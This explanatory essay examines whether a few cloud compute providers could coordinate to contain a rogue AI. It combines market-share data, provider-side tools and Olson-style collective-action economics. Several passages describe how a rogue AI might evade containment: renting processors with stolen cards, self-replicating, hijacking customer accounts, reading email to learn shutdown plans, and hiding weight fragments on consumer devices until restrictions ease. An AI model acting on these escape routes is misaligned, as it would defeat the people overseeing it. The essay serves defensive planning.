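# Can a Few Compute Providers Coordinate Against a Rogue AI?

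## What would compute providers have to do together against a rogue AI?

Advanced AI models run on specialised processors, usually thousands of them wired together in a data centre. A compute provider is a company that runs such data centres and rents out the processors or uses them itself. The largest, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Smaller providers called "neoclouds" do little besides rent out processors for AI work.

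A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and operator and obtains or keeps resources without permission. It needs processors to run, so a company that controls those processors has some control over it, even if the developer has lost it. A joint response is any action that two or more providers take against the same threat, from passing on a warning to cutting off service at an agreed time. Its usual aim would be containment, which means stopping the AI from running, spreading or gaining resources, even if some copies remain.

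Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses "containment" in nearly the same way, to mean that the system may survive but cannot operate freely. However, he is concerned with worse events. His definition of loss of control, taken from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". An AI agent that has opened a cloud account with a stolen card and rented eight processors falls well short of that, but it is still a rogue AI, and a provider would most like to catch it at this stage.

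### Who holds the processors

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The estimate, which does not cover every chip in the world, converts each type of chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100 processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, mostly in chips Google designed itself. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

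Shares of the general cloud market measure revenue from renting out computing of every kind. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026: Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% of a market worth $168 billion. Oracle and Alibaba followed with 4% each, SpaceX (which bought the AI developer xAI) with 3%, and Anthropic and CoreWeave with 2% each. The top three together had 61%, down from 62% a year earlier. But AI-specific services make up only about a third of this market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), and Meta, one of the five big owners of AI processors, is missing from the ranking because it has no cloud business. The 61% is therefore a poor guide to who could cut off a rogue AI, and the 71% is a better one.

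If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's total, that total is about 20 million, and the five companies' 71% share leaves nearly 6 million outside them. That is almost five times what Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was using for all its research and products at the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Much of this remainder is not available for the public to rent, and some of it is in China, but the rentable part is growing. TelecomTV names CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale among the fastest-growing smaller clouds, and ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026) counts nine neoclouds among the forty largest cloud providers in the second quarter of 2026. So a response might have to include more companies than before, even though ownership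 of AI processors grew more concentrated through 2025.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the source of the ownership figures, assigns each chip to the cloud company that owns it rather than the customer who runs models on it. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Meta owns chips and also rents from Google and CoreWeave. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now rents out capacity to Anthropic and Google. Summing the median estimates, the five leading AI developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 30% of the world total. The rest goes to other uses, from advertising systems to the workloads of ordinary cloud customers.

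Responding to a rogue AI is harder when computing capacity is rented through a chain of companies. Microsoft, for example, takes capacity from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. The neocloud can shut down the machines but presumably sees only Microsoft as its customer, while Microsoft holds the end user's account but doesn't run the machines. If a warning reaches only one of them, that company can't both identify the user and shut down the machines. Some data centres, including xAI's, also have several owners, which adds another party with an interest in keeping the machines on.

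### What a single provider can do

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of tools for providers. The paper is mostly advice to AI developers on restricting a model after release, and covers providers in an appendix. It includes them because a developer can limit or withdraw a model only while it controls access. If the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) have leaked or the model has copied itself elsewhere, the developer probably can't control the copies, but the company hosting them can still find out who rented the machines and shut those machines down. The paper compares this with websites that sell illegal drugs. Their owners often stay anonymous, so the authorities stop the sites by shutting down the server.

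If a rogue AI had copied its weights onto 200 rented processors, the provider would have to complete roughly eight tasks, and it would know less at each one than an outsider might expect.

A provider first has to notice suspicious activity. It knows how many chip-hours each account uses because it bills for them, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that reporting this takes no extra effort. It also sees how much data flows in and out, and to which addresses, but it does not ordinarily see what the processors are computing. A start-up answering customers' questions with a language model and a rogue AI running copies of itself can have much the same bill. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technical readiness of various controls, and its ratings show that turning machines off is easier than knowing whether to do so. It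 rates data-centre controls, such as kill-switches on chips or limits on the connections between them, "high", meaning that no technological hurdle stands in the way. It rates software that inspects tasks or code "low", meaning that there isn't even a working prototype. Monitoring doesn't interrupt anyone's service, but it affects every customer's confidentiality and will cast suspicion on firms that have merely grown fast.

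Several authors want cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks must under "know your customer" rules. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this for the riskier large rentals, such as a new user taking more than 1,000 chips for three months. The 200 processors in this case would fall below that threshold. So would 2,000 spread evenly over ten providers, each of which would see an unremarkable tenant. Barnett and colleagues propose strong identity checks, or proof that the customer is human, at clouds and also at online financial services and freelance-work platforms, since a rogue AI needs money and helpers too. A check establishes whose name is on the account, but not who is giving the orders. It fails altogether if the AI has broken into the account of a real company with a long payment record, because the innocent account holder then looks exactly like the culprit. Where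 checks work as intended, they burden small and foreign customers who have trouble producing documents.

Providers have to save evidence before they shut down the machines. They can copy disks and access logs without the customer's help, but they cannot read data encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Some clouds also offer machines whose working memory the provider cannot read. Anything in working memory is lost when the power is cut, and that may include the addresses of other copies of the AI. This is a reason to delay the shutdown, although the AI keeps running while the provider copies the data. O'Brien and colleagues want investigators to be able to establish afterwards who rented the machines and who built the underlying model, and they concede that hard cases may need more intrusive methods. If the account belongs to a hijacked company, the copied disks will also contain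 the records of that company's uninvolved clients.

With this information, the provider can warn others. A useful warning would include the names and payment details on the account, the network addresses it contacted, and a digital fingerprint of the weights file, which another provider could use to recognise the same file on its own disks if they are readable. The sender cannot see into its rivals' data centres, so it cannot say which of them has a copy. A mistaken warning does more harm than a mistaken suspension, because the customer may lose service at several companies at once and have to clear its name at each.

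Suspending the account prevents new rentals and normally halts the machines already running, but it only affects accounts that the provider has linked to the AI. The provider can go further by revoking credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove they may use a service. A rogue AI on a company's machines may have collected dozens of them, including some that give access to other accounts. The provider can cancel the credentials it issued, but if a key to a competitor's cloud was on the same disk, it can only tell the competitor. Cancelling a key also stops ordinary programs that rely on it from working, and the people who depend on those programs may not know why.

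O'Brien and colleagues describe a measure that would soften this. In their hypothetical case, a developer responds to misuse by cutting the number of requests each customer may send per hour, but exempts safety-critical users, such as emergency services, that it has listed in advance. A compute provider could keep a similar list, though an exempt hospital's account would then be an attractive one to steal.

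Isolating the network means blocking the machines' outside connections while leaving them running. This stops the AI from copying itself out or using tools on the internet, and it keeps the machines' memory intact for investigators. The provider can see and control traffic at the edge of its own network, but it can't stop a copy that has already left. If it can isolate exactly the 200 machines, few other tenants are affected. If the AI has worked its way into shared systems, the provider may have to close off a whole section of the data centre, which would cut off every tenant in it.

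The last task, switching the AI off, is physically the simplest. Barnett and colleagues call it relatively straightforward as long as the AI is confined to data centres, but they doubt it is feasible once a system has spread widely over personal computers. The number of innocent customers affected depends on how precisely the provider can target the shutdown. Gruetzemacher distinguishes measures that stay within one data centre from measures that close clusters or whole cloud regions, and he expects few cases in between. An incident that outgrows a single site will probably involve many copies or many cooperating systems, so closing two or three data centres would not be enough. If he is right, the damage to bystanders will jump once an incident spreads beyond one site, rather than rise smoothly with the incident's size.

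Providers would also have to decide when to turn the machines back on. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before the threat is gone would put everyone back where they started. He gives the hypothetical example of an AI that hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news for signs that restrictions are easing. He suggests that data centres first return to a "safe mode" for diagnosis, which would extend the outage for customers of a closed region beyond the shutdown itself.

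### Three degrees of joint response

Sharing warnings is the least demanding way for providers to work together. Each company decides for itself whether to investigate and whether to act on what it finds. If one company ignores a warning, the others are no worse off than before. The smallest neoclouds may gain the most, since they are the least likely to have staff who would have spotted the threat on their own.

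Acting in parallel requires more coordination. Several providers suspend accounts and cancel keys against the same AI over the same few hours or days, each on its own evidence and under its own contracts. They don't need to act at exactly the same time, but they do need a common description of the target, or one of them will shut out the AI while another shuts out one of its victims.

To cut off service simultaneously, providers also have to coordinate their timing, so that the AI has no open provider to move to while the first one acts. They have to agree on which accounts and machines to cut off, who gives the order, and what happens if one company isn't ready. They also have to keep the plan from the AI, which may be reading the email of a hijacked customer or even of a provider. And they have to wait for the slowest member while the AI keeps running at all of them. This arrangement is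 the harshest for innocent customers whenever the cutoff goes beyond single accounts. Careful firms keep a backup with a second provider in case the first one fails, and closing shared systems at both providers simultaneously can take away both.

### What the published plans ask of providers

The plans give less detail on this than their titles suggest. O'Brien and colleagues want developers, regulators and compute providers to write a shared playbook. For each type of incident, it would set out what information and tools each party has, what it is responsible and liable for, when it must inform the others, and how they reach decisions. They also propose a "phone line" between governments and providers, so that the police can alert a cloud provider to misuse. This is a good outline, but they leave the playbook itself for others to write, and it mainly covers how a provider works with developers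 and authorities. Duties between providers, such as Amazon's to Google, would have to be added.

Three plans followed in 2025, which Gruetzemacher summarises briefly. At the research institute RAND, Somani and colleagues proposed an emergency preparedness framework that stresses organisational readiness and coordination among many parties, and Boudreaux and colleagues argued that planning is urgent and outlined the institutions it would need. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, produced a playbook that Gruetzemacher considers the most thorough and specific up to then. He mentions no arrangement between compute providers in these summaries. The coordination in the framework by Somani and colleagues could include one, but it could equally mean coordination between ministries and AI laboratories. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,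 also writing in 2025, envisage governments ordering a shutdown. Their emergency list has providers check identities and use machines that the authorities can locate and switch off.

Gruetzemacher's framework distinguishes an AI that works against its controllers from an accident among AI systems that nobody intends, such as automated agents reacting to each other faster than people can follow. He argues that accidents call for circuit-breakers, which are automatic measures installed in advance and quick to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. An adversary calls for escalating measures, which people authorise step by step and keep in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. The lowest level is closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems. The next includes "compute infrastructure denial",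 shutting down parts of networks, and a coordinated international response. The highest level in his framework is shutting down power and production, which would have catastrophic side effects.

A rogue AI calls for the escalating measures, which Gruetzemacher thinks take national-security authorisation to prepare, whereas companies and governments could install circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty. He describes a short phase in which a capable system has broken free but still depends on identifiable computers and has not yet built up reserves elsewhere. Denying it processors would work best during this phase, but this is also when a procedure that needs approval from successively higher authorities is most likely to come too late. He leaves two ways around the problem. A provider can take the lowest-level measures against machines in a single data centre without any coordinated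 restriction of infrastructure. He also allows for automatic circuit-breakers against adversaries, with extreme thresholds, where the loss of control has already damaged people's ability to respond.

Neither of these gets several companies to act at once. Compute infrastructure denial would require that, but Gruetzemacher includes it on his ladder without dividing the work among Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the other providers. The closest he comes to an agreed time for action is a proposal for simultaneous shutdowns across several countries under protocols negotiated in advance. He lists it among the circuit-breakers for accidents.

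## Why would a small group find it easier to act?

When a compute provider stops a rogue AI, its competitors are safer too. Economists call such a benefit a public good, meaning that it reaches every member of a group, whether or not they helped produce it. Benefiting without contributing is called free riding. A company that expects others to act has a reason to wait, and if every company waits, the AI keeps running, even though all of them would gain from stopping it.

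The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) set out the standard theory of when groups get past this problem. Olson pointed out that people who share an interest won't necessarily act on it as a single person would, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal, though many social scientists at the time assumed they would. Each member weighs the full burden of its own contribution against only its own share of the benefit. In a large group that share is usually too small to justify contributing, but in a small one it may be large enough for at least one member to act.

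### When one member pays for everyone

If a public good is worth V to the whole group and costs C, a member who receives a fraction F of that value comes out ahead by paying the entire cost when F × V > C, or equivalently when F > C/V.

Suppose four providers could all use a tool that recognises a particular rogue AI on their machines. Any one of them can build it and give copies to the others at almost no cost. The tool costs $35 million to build and would save the four of them $100 million in losses, so C/V is 0.35.

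| Provider | Share of the gain | Gain ($m) | Pays ($m) | Net gain ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| B | 30% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| C | 20% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| D | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Provider A pays, because 40 is more than 35. The other three, which would not have paid alone, no longer need to. A had the most to lose and ends up with the smallest net gain of the four. Olson called this tendency the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he meant no moral judgement.

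If the same $100 million were divided among twenty equal firms, each would gain $5 million from a tool that costs $35 million, so none would build it alone. At least eight would have to agree to split the cost, and with eight, each would pay about $4.4 million to gain $5 million.

In this calculation, whether any firm builds the tool alone depends on the largest single share of the gain. Four equal firms would gain $25 million each, and none of them would pay for the tool alone either. But if one of twenty firms had 40% of the gain and the other nineteen shared the rest, that firm would build the tool, just as provider A does. A small group helps mainly because one of its members is likely to have a large share.

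Real providers have smaller shares than A. Amazon has 26% of cloud revenue, and Google owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. If losses from a rogue AI followed either measure, no provider would pay $35 million for this tool alone, although the largest would pay for one that cost $20 million. Amazon and Microsoft together have 45% of cloud revenue, so they could split the $35 million and both gain. An agreement between two firms is much easier to reach than one among eight.

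Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough to pay for the public good alone, as A does. An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough for members to notice whether another is contributing. The twenty equal firms probably belong here. If eight of them share the cost and one drops out, the bill for each of the other seven rises to $5 million and wipes out their gain, so they would notice. Olson thought such a group might or might not provide the good, and would need at least some coordination to do so.

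In a latent group, such as a thousand small firms that would each gain $100,000, nobody notices whether any one member contributes. Olson argued that such a group would act only if each member faced a "selective incentive", a reward for contributing or a punishment for not contributing.

Even in a privileged group, Provider A might hold back in the hope that B and C, who would gain $50 million between them, will build the tool together. Olson conceded this in a footnote but thought it unlikely that everyone would wait forever. That is less reassuring here, because even a temporary delay gives a rogue AI time to copy itself.

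### Why more members make it harder

Olson gave three reasons why larger groups find it harder to act, and their effects are cumulative. As a group grows, each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, so each has less reason to contribute and the group falls further short of the best amount of the shared good. It also becomes less likely that any few members will gain enough to provide the good by themselves. And organising takes more work, because there are more members to find, talk to and bargain with.

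How easily members notice each other's contributions depends only partly on the size of the group. Olson acknowledged that a group can make contributions easier to see by publishing them. Free-riding would be harder among twenty providers that told each other every month how many suspicious accounts they had investigated than among five that kept those numbers secret.

A group has to do most of its organising before it achieves anything. Five companies need at most ten direct lines between their security teams, whereas forty would need 780, or a central office that somebody has to pay for. A group already organised for another purpose avoids much of this work, so providers whose security staff already exchange warnings about ordinary hackers start with an advantage, however many of them there are.

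Olson cited a study of committees by the sociologist John James as evidence that small groups get more done. In a large bank, the subgroups that took action had 6.5 members on average, and those that did not had 14. Subcommittees of the US Senate averaged 5.4 members. But the bank's secretary explained that the bank kept committees small when it expected action and made them large when it wanted opinions, so the task may have determined the size. Committees also differ from groups of companies because their members don't normally pay for the committee's decisions themselves.

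Companies that compete for customers can still form a group with a common interest, in Olson's sense. He observed that firms want fewer rivals when they try to keep prices up, but want as many partners as possible when they lobby for a lower tax, because an extra beneficiary takes nothing from the others. A defence against a rogue AI is more like the tax cut. Antitrust authorities will still worry that firms which can agree on a defence can also agree on prices.

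### Why the largest firm stops too soon

Even if one provider pays for some defence, the group may still have too little. Suppose that after building its tool, provider A could spend another $35 million on a second layer of checks that would save the group another $60 million. The group would be $25 million better off, but A would get only 40% of the saving, or $24 million. That is less than the layer would cost, so A stops after the first tool. B, C and D would each gain even less from the second layer, so none of them buys it either.

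A firm that gets 40% of the gain stops spending once another dollar saves the group less than $2.50, and a firm that gets 25% stops at $4. Olson showed that members acting voluntarily will spend the amount that is best for the group only if they split each additional cost in the same proportions as the gain from it. Here A would pay $14 million of the second $35 million, B $10.5 million, C $7 million and D $3.5 million, and each would gain more than it paid. To agree on these shares, the firms would have to tell each other how much a rogue AI could cost them, and each would have a reason to understate the figure.

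Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, worked this out for military alliances, where the public good is deterrence of a common enemy. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, with the same costs. Each would buy some defence alone, but once they are allied, each also benefits from what the other buys. Big Atlantis cuts back until the two together have as much as it would have bought by itself. That is more than Little Atlantis would have chosen, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. In this simple version, the alliance has no more defence than Big Atlantis would have had alone.

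The result is less extreme when Olson and Zeckhauser account for income. A country that gets free protection is in effect richer, and it spends some of that extra wealth on defence. A country that has already spent heavily on defence becomes more reluctant to spend more. So the small ally contributes something, but less than its proportionate share.

They tested the prediction on 1964 figures for fourteen of NATO's fifteen members, leaving out Iceland, which had no armed forces. The United States had by far the largest economy and spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg had the smallest and spent 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. This was statistically significant at the 5% level, but it depends heavily on two countries. Without the United States,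 the correlation falls to 0.36, which is no longer significant with thirteen countries. Without Portugal, it rises to 0.73.

Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the fourteen but spent the second-largest share of it on defense, 7.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser explain cases like this by the private benefits a contribution can bring the country that makes it. Portugal wanted troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO, but the same troops strengthened the alliance. Such private benefits make the shortage smaller and the burden more evenly shared. Oddly, they concluded that allies who distrust each other may end up with larger forces, because each is also arming against the others, although the forces will be less well coordinated.

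Monitoring for rogue AIs also benefits the provider that does it. The staff and software that can find a rogue AI can also find thieves who rent machines with stolen cards, and a provider would want to catch those thieves even if it had no competitors to protect. Providers have less reason to do work that is useful only to other companies, such as writing up a warning so that a rival can act on it.

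Olson and Zeckhauser also doubted that a large ally can use threats to make small ones pay more. If the United States had threatened to disarm unless Belgium spent more, it would have put itself in the greatest danger, and Belgium knew this. Amazon would be in the same position if it threatened to stop looking for rogue AIs until the small neoclouds contributed their share.

All-out war is an exception to unequal burdens, because a country may then spend as much as it can no matter what its allies do. The paper's example is Britain, which kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American help grew. Providers might behave like this once a rogue AI was visibly destroying their businesses, but the easiest time to stop it would have been earlier, when the danger still looked small enough to leave to someone else.

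### When a larger group does better

Olson summed up his argument with "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". His critics accept that free riding exists, and most accept that each member gives less as the group grows, but they deny that the total has to fall. Ten people who give $4 each raise $40, which is more than the $30 raised by five people who give $6 each.

Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, asked how a member responds when the others do more. Suppose Microsoft assigns ten more investigators to rogue AIs. In Chamberlin's terms, the defence is an inferior good if Google then withdraws ten or more of its own investigators, a normal good if Google withdraws fewer than ten, and a superior good if Google adds some. In the normal case, cuts by other members only partly cancel a new member's contribution, so the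 total rises with group size.

Chamberlin's reversal therefore holds only if the good is normal and purely public, so that newcomers don't use up any of the benefit. The simple version of Big and Little Atlantis fails the first condition, because every unit one ally adds lets the other cut a whole unit. Even where both conditions are met, part of Olson's claim still holds, because each new member also raises the amount that would be best for the group, so the shortfall can grow even as the total grows.

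In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) focus on how the cost of a good changes when more people share it. In their first example, where Olson is right, a university department needs computer terminals that all its members can use, and a bigger department needs more of them. They calculate that a $500 terminal improves the buyer's access by a tenth in a department of ten and by a hundredth in a department of a hundred. She would have to value full access at more than $5,000 to buy one in the small department, and at more than $50,000 in the large one.

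Their opposite case is a fee for connecting a whole computer centre to an international network, which stays the same however many people use the connection. Suppose that one user in a hundred is willing and able to pay it alone. A centre with ten users has about a 10% chance of including such a person. With a hundred users the chance is about 60%, and with a thousand it is almost certain. The other users don't deter her from paying, because their use of the connection takes nothing away from hers.

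A larger group may need to organise fewer people than a smaller one, but only if the cost of what they want stays fixed, or nearly so, as the group grows. The effect is stronger when members differ a lot from one another. Oliver and Marwell give the example of a $125 program whose users would contribute $5 each on average. If all the users are alike, it takes 25 of them to buy it. If a few are much more generous than the rest, a group of 100 can buy it with 15 contributors and a group of 10,000 with only seven, because the larger group contains more of the very generous people. Olson had seen that a large group might be provided for in this way, but he dismissed the case as trivial in practice and added that the amount provided would be far too small.

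The two sides are partly describing different kinds of growth. In the example with twenty equal providers, the total gain stayed at $100 million and more firms divided it. In Oliver and Marwell's computer centre, each newcomer adds a gain of their own without reducing anyone else's. Cloud computing can grow in both ways. If small providers take customers from Amazon, Amazon has less at stake in stopping a rogue AI, but if they find new customers, Amazon's stake is unchanged and more companies might help. The three largest clouds' share of revenue fell by only one percentage point in a year, so most of the recent growth in the number of providers has not taken business from the companies most likely to act.

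Whether a small group finds it easier to act also depends on the type of work. A digital fingerprint of the AI's weights costs about the same to produce whether five companies use it or fifty, and a larger group is more likely to include a company able and willing to produce it. But the cost of searching every provider's disks rises with the number of providers. Olson's problem then returns if a few firms have to pay for everyone's search, as they might if the smallest neoclouds can't afford it.

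Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, found that the small-group advantage can reverse even when members have to divide the prize. In their model, several groups compete for a prize, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The new assumption is that effort gets harder for each person to give as they give more, just as the tenth hour of work in a day is harder to spare than the first.

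The outcome depends on how fast the cost of extra effort rises. Esteban and Ray measure this by an elasticity, α, the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of effort goes up when a person's effort increases by 1%. Suppose for now that a group competing for a purely private prize doubles in size and rival groups don't change their effort. Each member's share of the prize halves. With α = 0.5, each member cuts their effort to a quarter, and the group's total effort halves. With α = 1, each gives half as much and the total stays the same. With α = 2, each still gives about 71% as much, and the total rises by about 41%.

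The general condition also covers prizes that are partly public. If θ is the share of a member's benefit that does not shrink as the group grows, a larger group has a better chance of winning when θ is at least 1 − α. If α is greater than 1, the condition holds for any prize. If α is 0.4, at least 60% of the benefit has to be public. Olson's result is guaranteed for groups of every size only when the cost of effort doesn't rise and the prize is entirely private.

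A response to a rogue AI may well meet this condition. A company can't hire and train a hundred specialists in a weekend, however much it spends. It can move ten investigators from routine work with little disruption, but moving another fifty would leave other emergencies unattended. Fifty companies lending four people each might therefore do more than two companies lending a hundred each.

However, Esteban and Ray assume that all members of a group are identical, and they explicitly set aside members who would provide the good alone. Olson's case for privileged groups depends on such members. Esteban and Ray's result is a reason to want smaller providers involved, but it doesn't show that many small providers would do better than a group that includes a provider as large as Amazon. They also find that when the prize is wholly private, each member of a larger group is worse off even if the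 group wins more often, which would give firms a reason to prefer a small group.

### What people do in experiments

Laboratory experiments can vary the number of members and the return on each contribution separately, though the two usually change together outside the laboratory. Each participant receives some tokens and divides them between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account is worth, say, one cent to its owner. A token in the group account pays a smaller amount to every member, including the contributor. The marginal per capita return is this smaller amount divided by the token's private value.

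At a return of 0.3, each cent contributed pays every member of the group 0.3 cents, including the giver. The group as a whole receives 1.2 cents if it has four members and 30 cents if it has a hundred. In either case, a participant who cares only about their own money should give nothing, because they lose 0.7 cents on every cent they contribute. At a return of 0.75 they should still give nothing, although they lose only a quarter of a cent each time.

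*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) varied both the number of members and the return to each. Larger groups did worse when each member's return fell as the group grew, as happens when a benefit becomes crowded. This fits Olson's first reason, that each member's share shrinks, and Oliver and Marwell's view that growth harms a group when newcomers dilute the benefit.

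*Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports a later series of experiments with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100, at returns from 0.04 to 0.75. According to a summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best possible outcome than groups of 4 and 10 when the return was 0.3. At a return of 0.75, size made no significant difference. One possible reason the larger groups did better at 0.3 is that people care about the others in their group, and at a fixed return the same sacrifice does much more good in a group of 100 than in a small one.

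*The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* (Weimann et al., 2018) reports experiments with up to 100 participants in which each contribution had an almost negligible effect. The large groups still provided the public good in the same way as small ones. This is stronger evidence against Olson than the earlier findings, because he was sure that nobody would contribute under these conditions.

Companies may not behave like these participants. A person in a laboratory gives up a few dollars at most and may enjoy being generous, whereas a manager who spends $35 million on other firms' safety has to justify it to the board. The standard game also gives every member the same return, so it provides little evidence about whether a member with a very large stake will pay for everyone. The experiments undermine the claim that large groups are bound to fail, but they do little to strengthen or weaken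 Olson's point about provider A.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. In *Group Size and Collective Action*, Agrawal and Goyal compared 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that protect their forests through joint monitoring, and found that medium-sized villages did much better than small or large ones. Oliver and Marwell's work suggests why the small ones might struggle. Some goods require a large minimum contribution, which a small group may be unable to raise however well it organises. In Wang and Zudenkova's (2014) theoretical model, where people meet repeatedly and are sometimes unable to contribute, adding members also helps at first and then hurts.

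A joint defence would have some minimum cost. The hyperscalers could probably afford it, but a handful of neoclouds trying to build one without them might not be able to.

### Harm that falls outside the group

So far the $100 million has stood for the providers' own losses, but most of the people a rogue AI could hurt are not compute providers. A provider loses rent if the AI paid with a stolen card, has to repair its systems if the AI broke into them, and may lose customers who no longer trust it. If the AI pays its bills with money stolen elsewhere, the provider earns money from it for a while. The other victims include the company whose account the AI hijacked, the people it defrauds, and the hospital whose network it attacks from rented machines.

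Olson similarly expected towns to provide too few roads and schools, because each town counts only the benefits to its own residents and not those to people from neighbouring towns. In his theory, the "group" is everyone who gains from the public good. For a defence against a rogue AI, that group is very large, and nearly all its members are ordinary people and firms that cannot switch off a data centre. The providers are a small subgroup that can act, but they receive only part of the total gain.

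Suppose the tool would prevent $1 billion of harm, of which $100 million would fall on the four providers in the same proportions as before. If it costs $35 million, provider A still builds it, and the public is protected at no cost. If it costs $60 million, no provider would build it alone, but A and B together would avoid $70 million of harm and could agree to split the cost. If it costs $150 million, the four would not build it even together, because they would spend more than the $100 million of harm they would avoid. Yet building it would make society as a whole $850 million better off.

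A smaller group doesn't solve this. If the four providers merged into one company, it would build the $60 million tool without having to negotiate with anyone, but it still wouldn't build the $150 million one. The merged company would bear a tenth of the harm, so it would stop spending once another dollar prevented less than $10 of harm to everyone. Provider A, which bears 40% of that tenth, stops once another dollar prevents less than $25. Concentration therefore brings spending closer to what is best for the providers as a group, but even a single company would spend less than is best for everyone.

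The one-tenth is an assumption, and the real fraction would vary with what the AI did. An AI that damaged the data centres would hurt the providers most, while one that quietly used them to attack a power grid might do the providers very little harm until somebody traced the attack back to their data centres.

Governments can raise the fraction of the harm that providers bear by making them compensate victims when they ignore clear warnings. This would be a selective incentive in Olson's sense, since it punishes the company that fails to act. Building the $150 million tool together would be worthwhile for the four providers only if they bore more than 15% of the total harm, and A would build it alone only if they bore more than 37.5%. But a provider that must pay for missed rogue AIs, and not for wrongly suspended customers, will suspend too many customers, which also harms outsiders.

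## Does stopping a rogue AI need one provider or all of them?

When provider A built its detection tool, B, C and D could all use copies of it, so one company's work protected all four. But each provider can switch off only its own machines. If a rogue AI is running at Google and Google does nothing, the AI survives however quickly Amazon acts.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, built a theory around this kind of difference. Economists had usually assumed that a group gets the sum of its members' contributions. Hirshleifer added best-shot tasks, where the group gets only the largest contribution, and weakest-link tasks, where it gets only the smallest. If three providers contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort, the group gets 16 units when contributions add up, 9 in a best-shot task and 2 in a weakest-link task.

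In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses the defence of a city to show when each rule applies. If the city depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers will climb over the lowest stretch of the wall, the builder who did least determines whether the city falls. If there are several walls and only the highest one matters, the work on the others is wasted.

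### Sorting the parts of a joint response

Finding a detection signature is close to a best-shot task. A signature is any pattern by which a provider can recognise the AI, such as a fingerprint of its weights file or an unusual sequence of network connections. Once one company has a good signature, the others need only a copy of it. A second signature that works differently is still worth having, because a fingerprint stops matching if the AI changes even one number in its weights. Preserving a sample of the AI for investigators is also close to a best-shot task, because one complete copy is enough.

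For some of the work, the providers' contributions add together. If investigators have a million log entries to read, each additional analyst shortens the job, whichever company the analyst works for.

Denying a rogue AI computing power is close to a weakest-link task, since the AI can survive at any provider that still rents to it. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that nobody can contain a self-copying AI agent at a single point, because every copy has to be disabled.

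Free riding is worst in best-shot tasks. Hirshleifer showed that a group falls further short of the ideal amount in a best-shot task than in the ordinary case where contributions add up, and less far short in a weakest-link task. A company that expects a rival to find a signature gains almost nothing by searching too. But a company that does less than its share of a weakest-link task lowers the result for itself and everyone else. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same ordering in the laboratory. Hirshleifer thought the weaker free riding in weakest-link tasks helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

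A weakest-link task can still turn out poorly. Varian showed that the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for the whole group. Suppose the hyperscalers inspect every large new rental, while a neocloud with two security staff inspects one in ten. A rogue AI that tries them all will probably get its processors from the neocloud. The hyperscalers gain nothing by inspecting more carefully and would do better to pay for a third inspector at the neocloud.

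Varian found that when members' costs differ, adding members makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include a company for which the work is very expensive. When reliability depends on the members' combined effort, adding members makes the system more reliable, because one company that can do the work cheaply is enough.

The type of task also affects how a government should make providers liable for harm. If one company must compensate the others whenever the defence fails, the others have no reason to make an effort. That does no damage when one company can do all the work, but a weakest-link task needs effort from every company. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only a company that falls below it has to pay.

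### The chance that every provider acts

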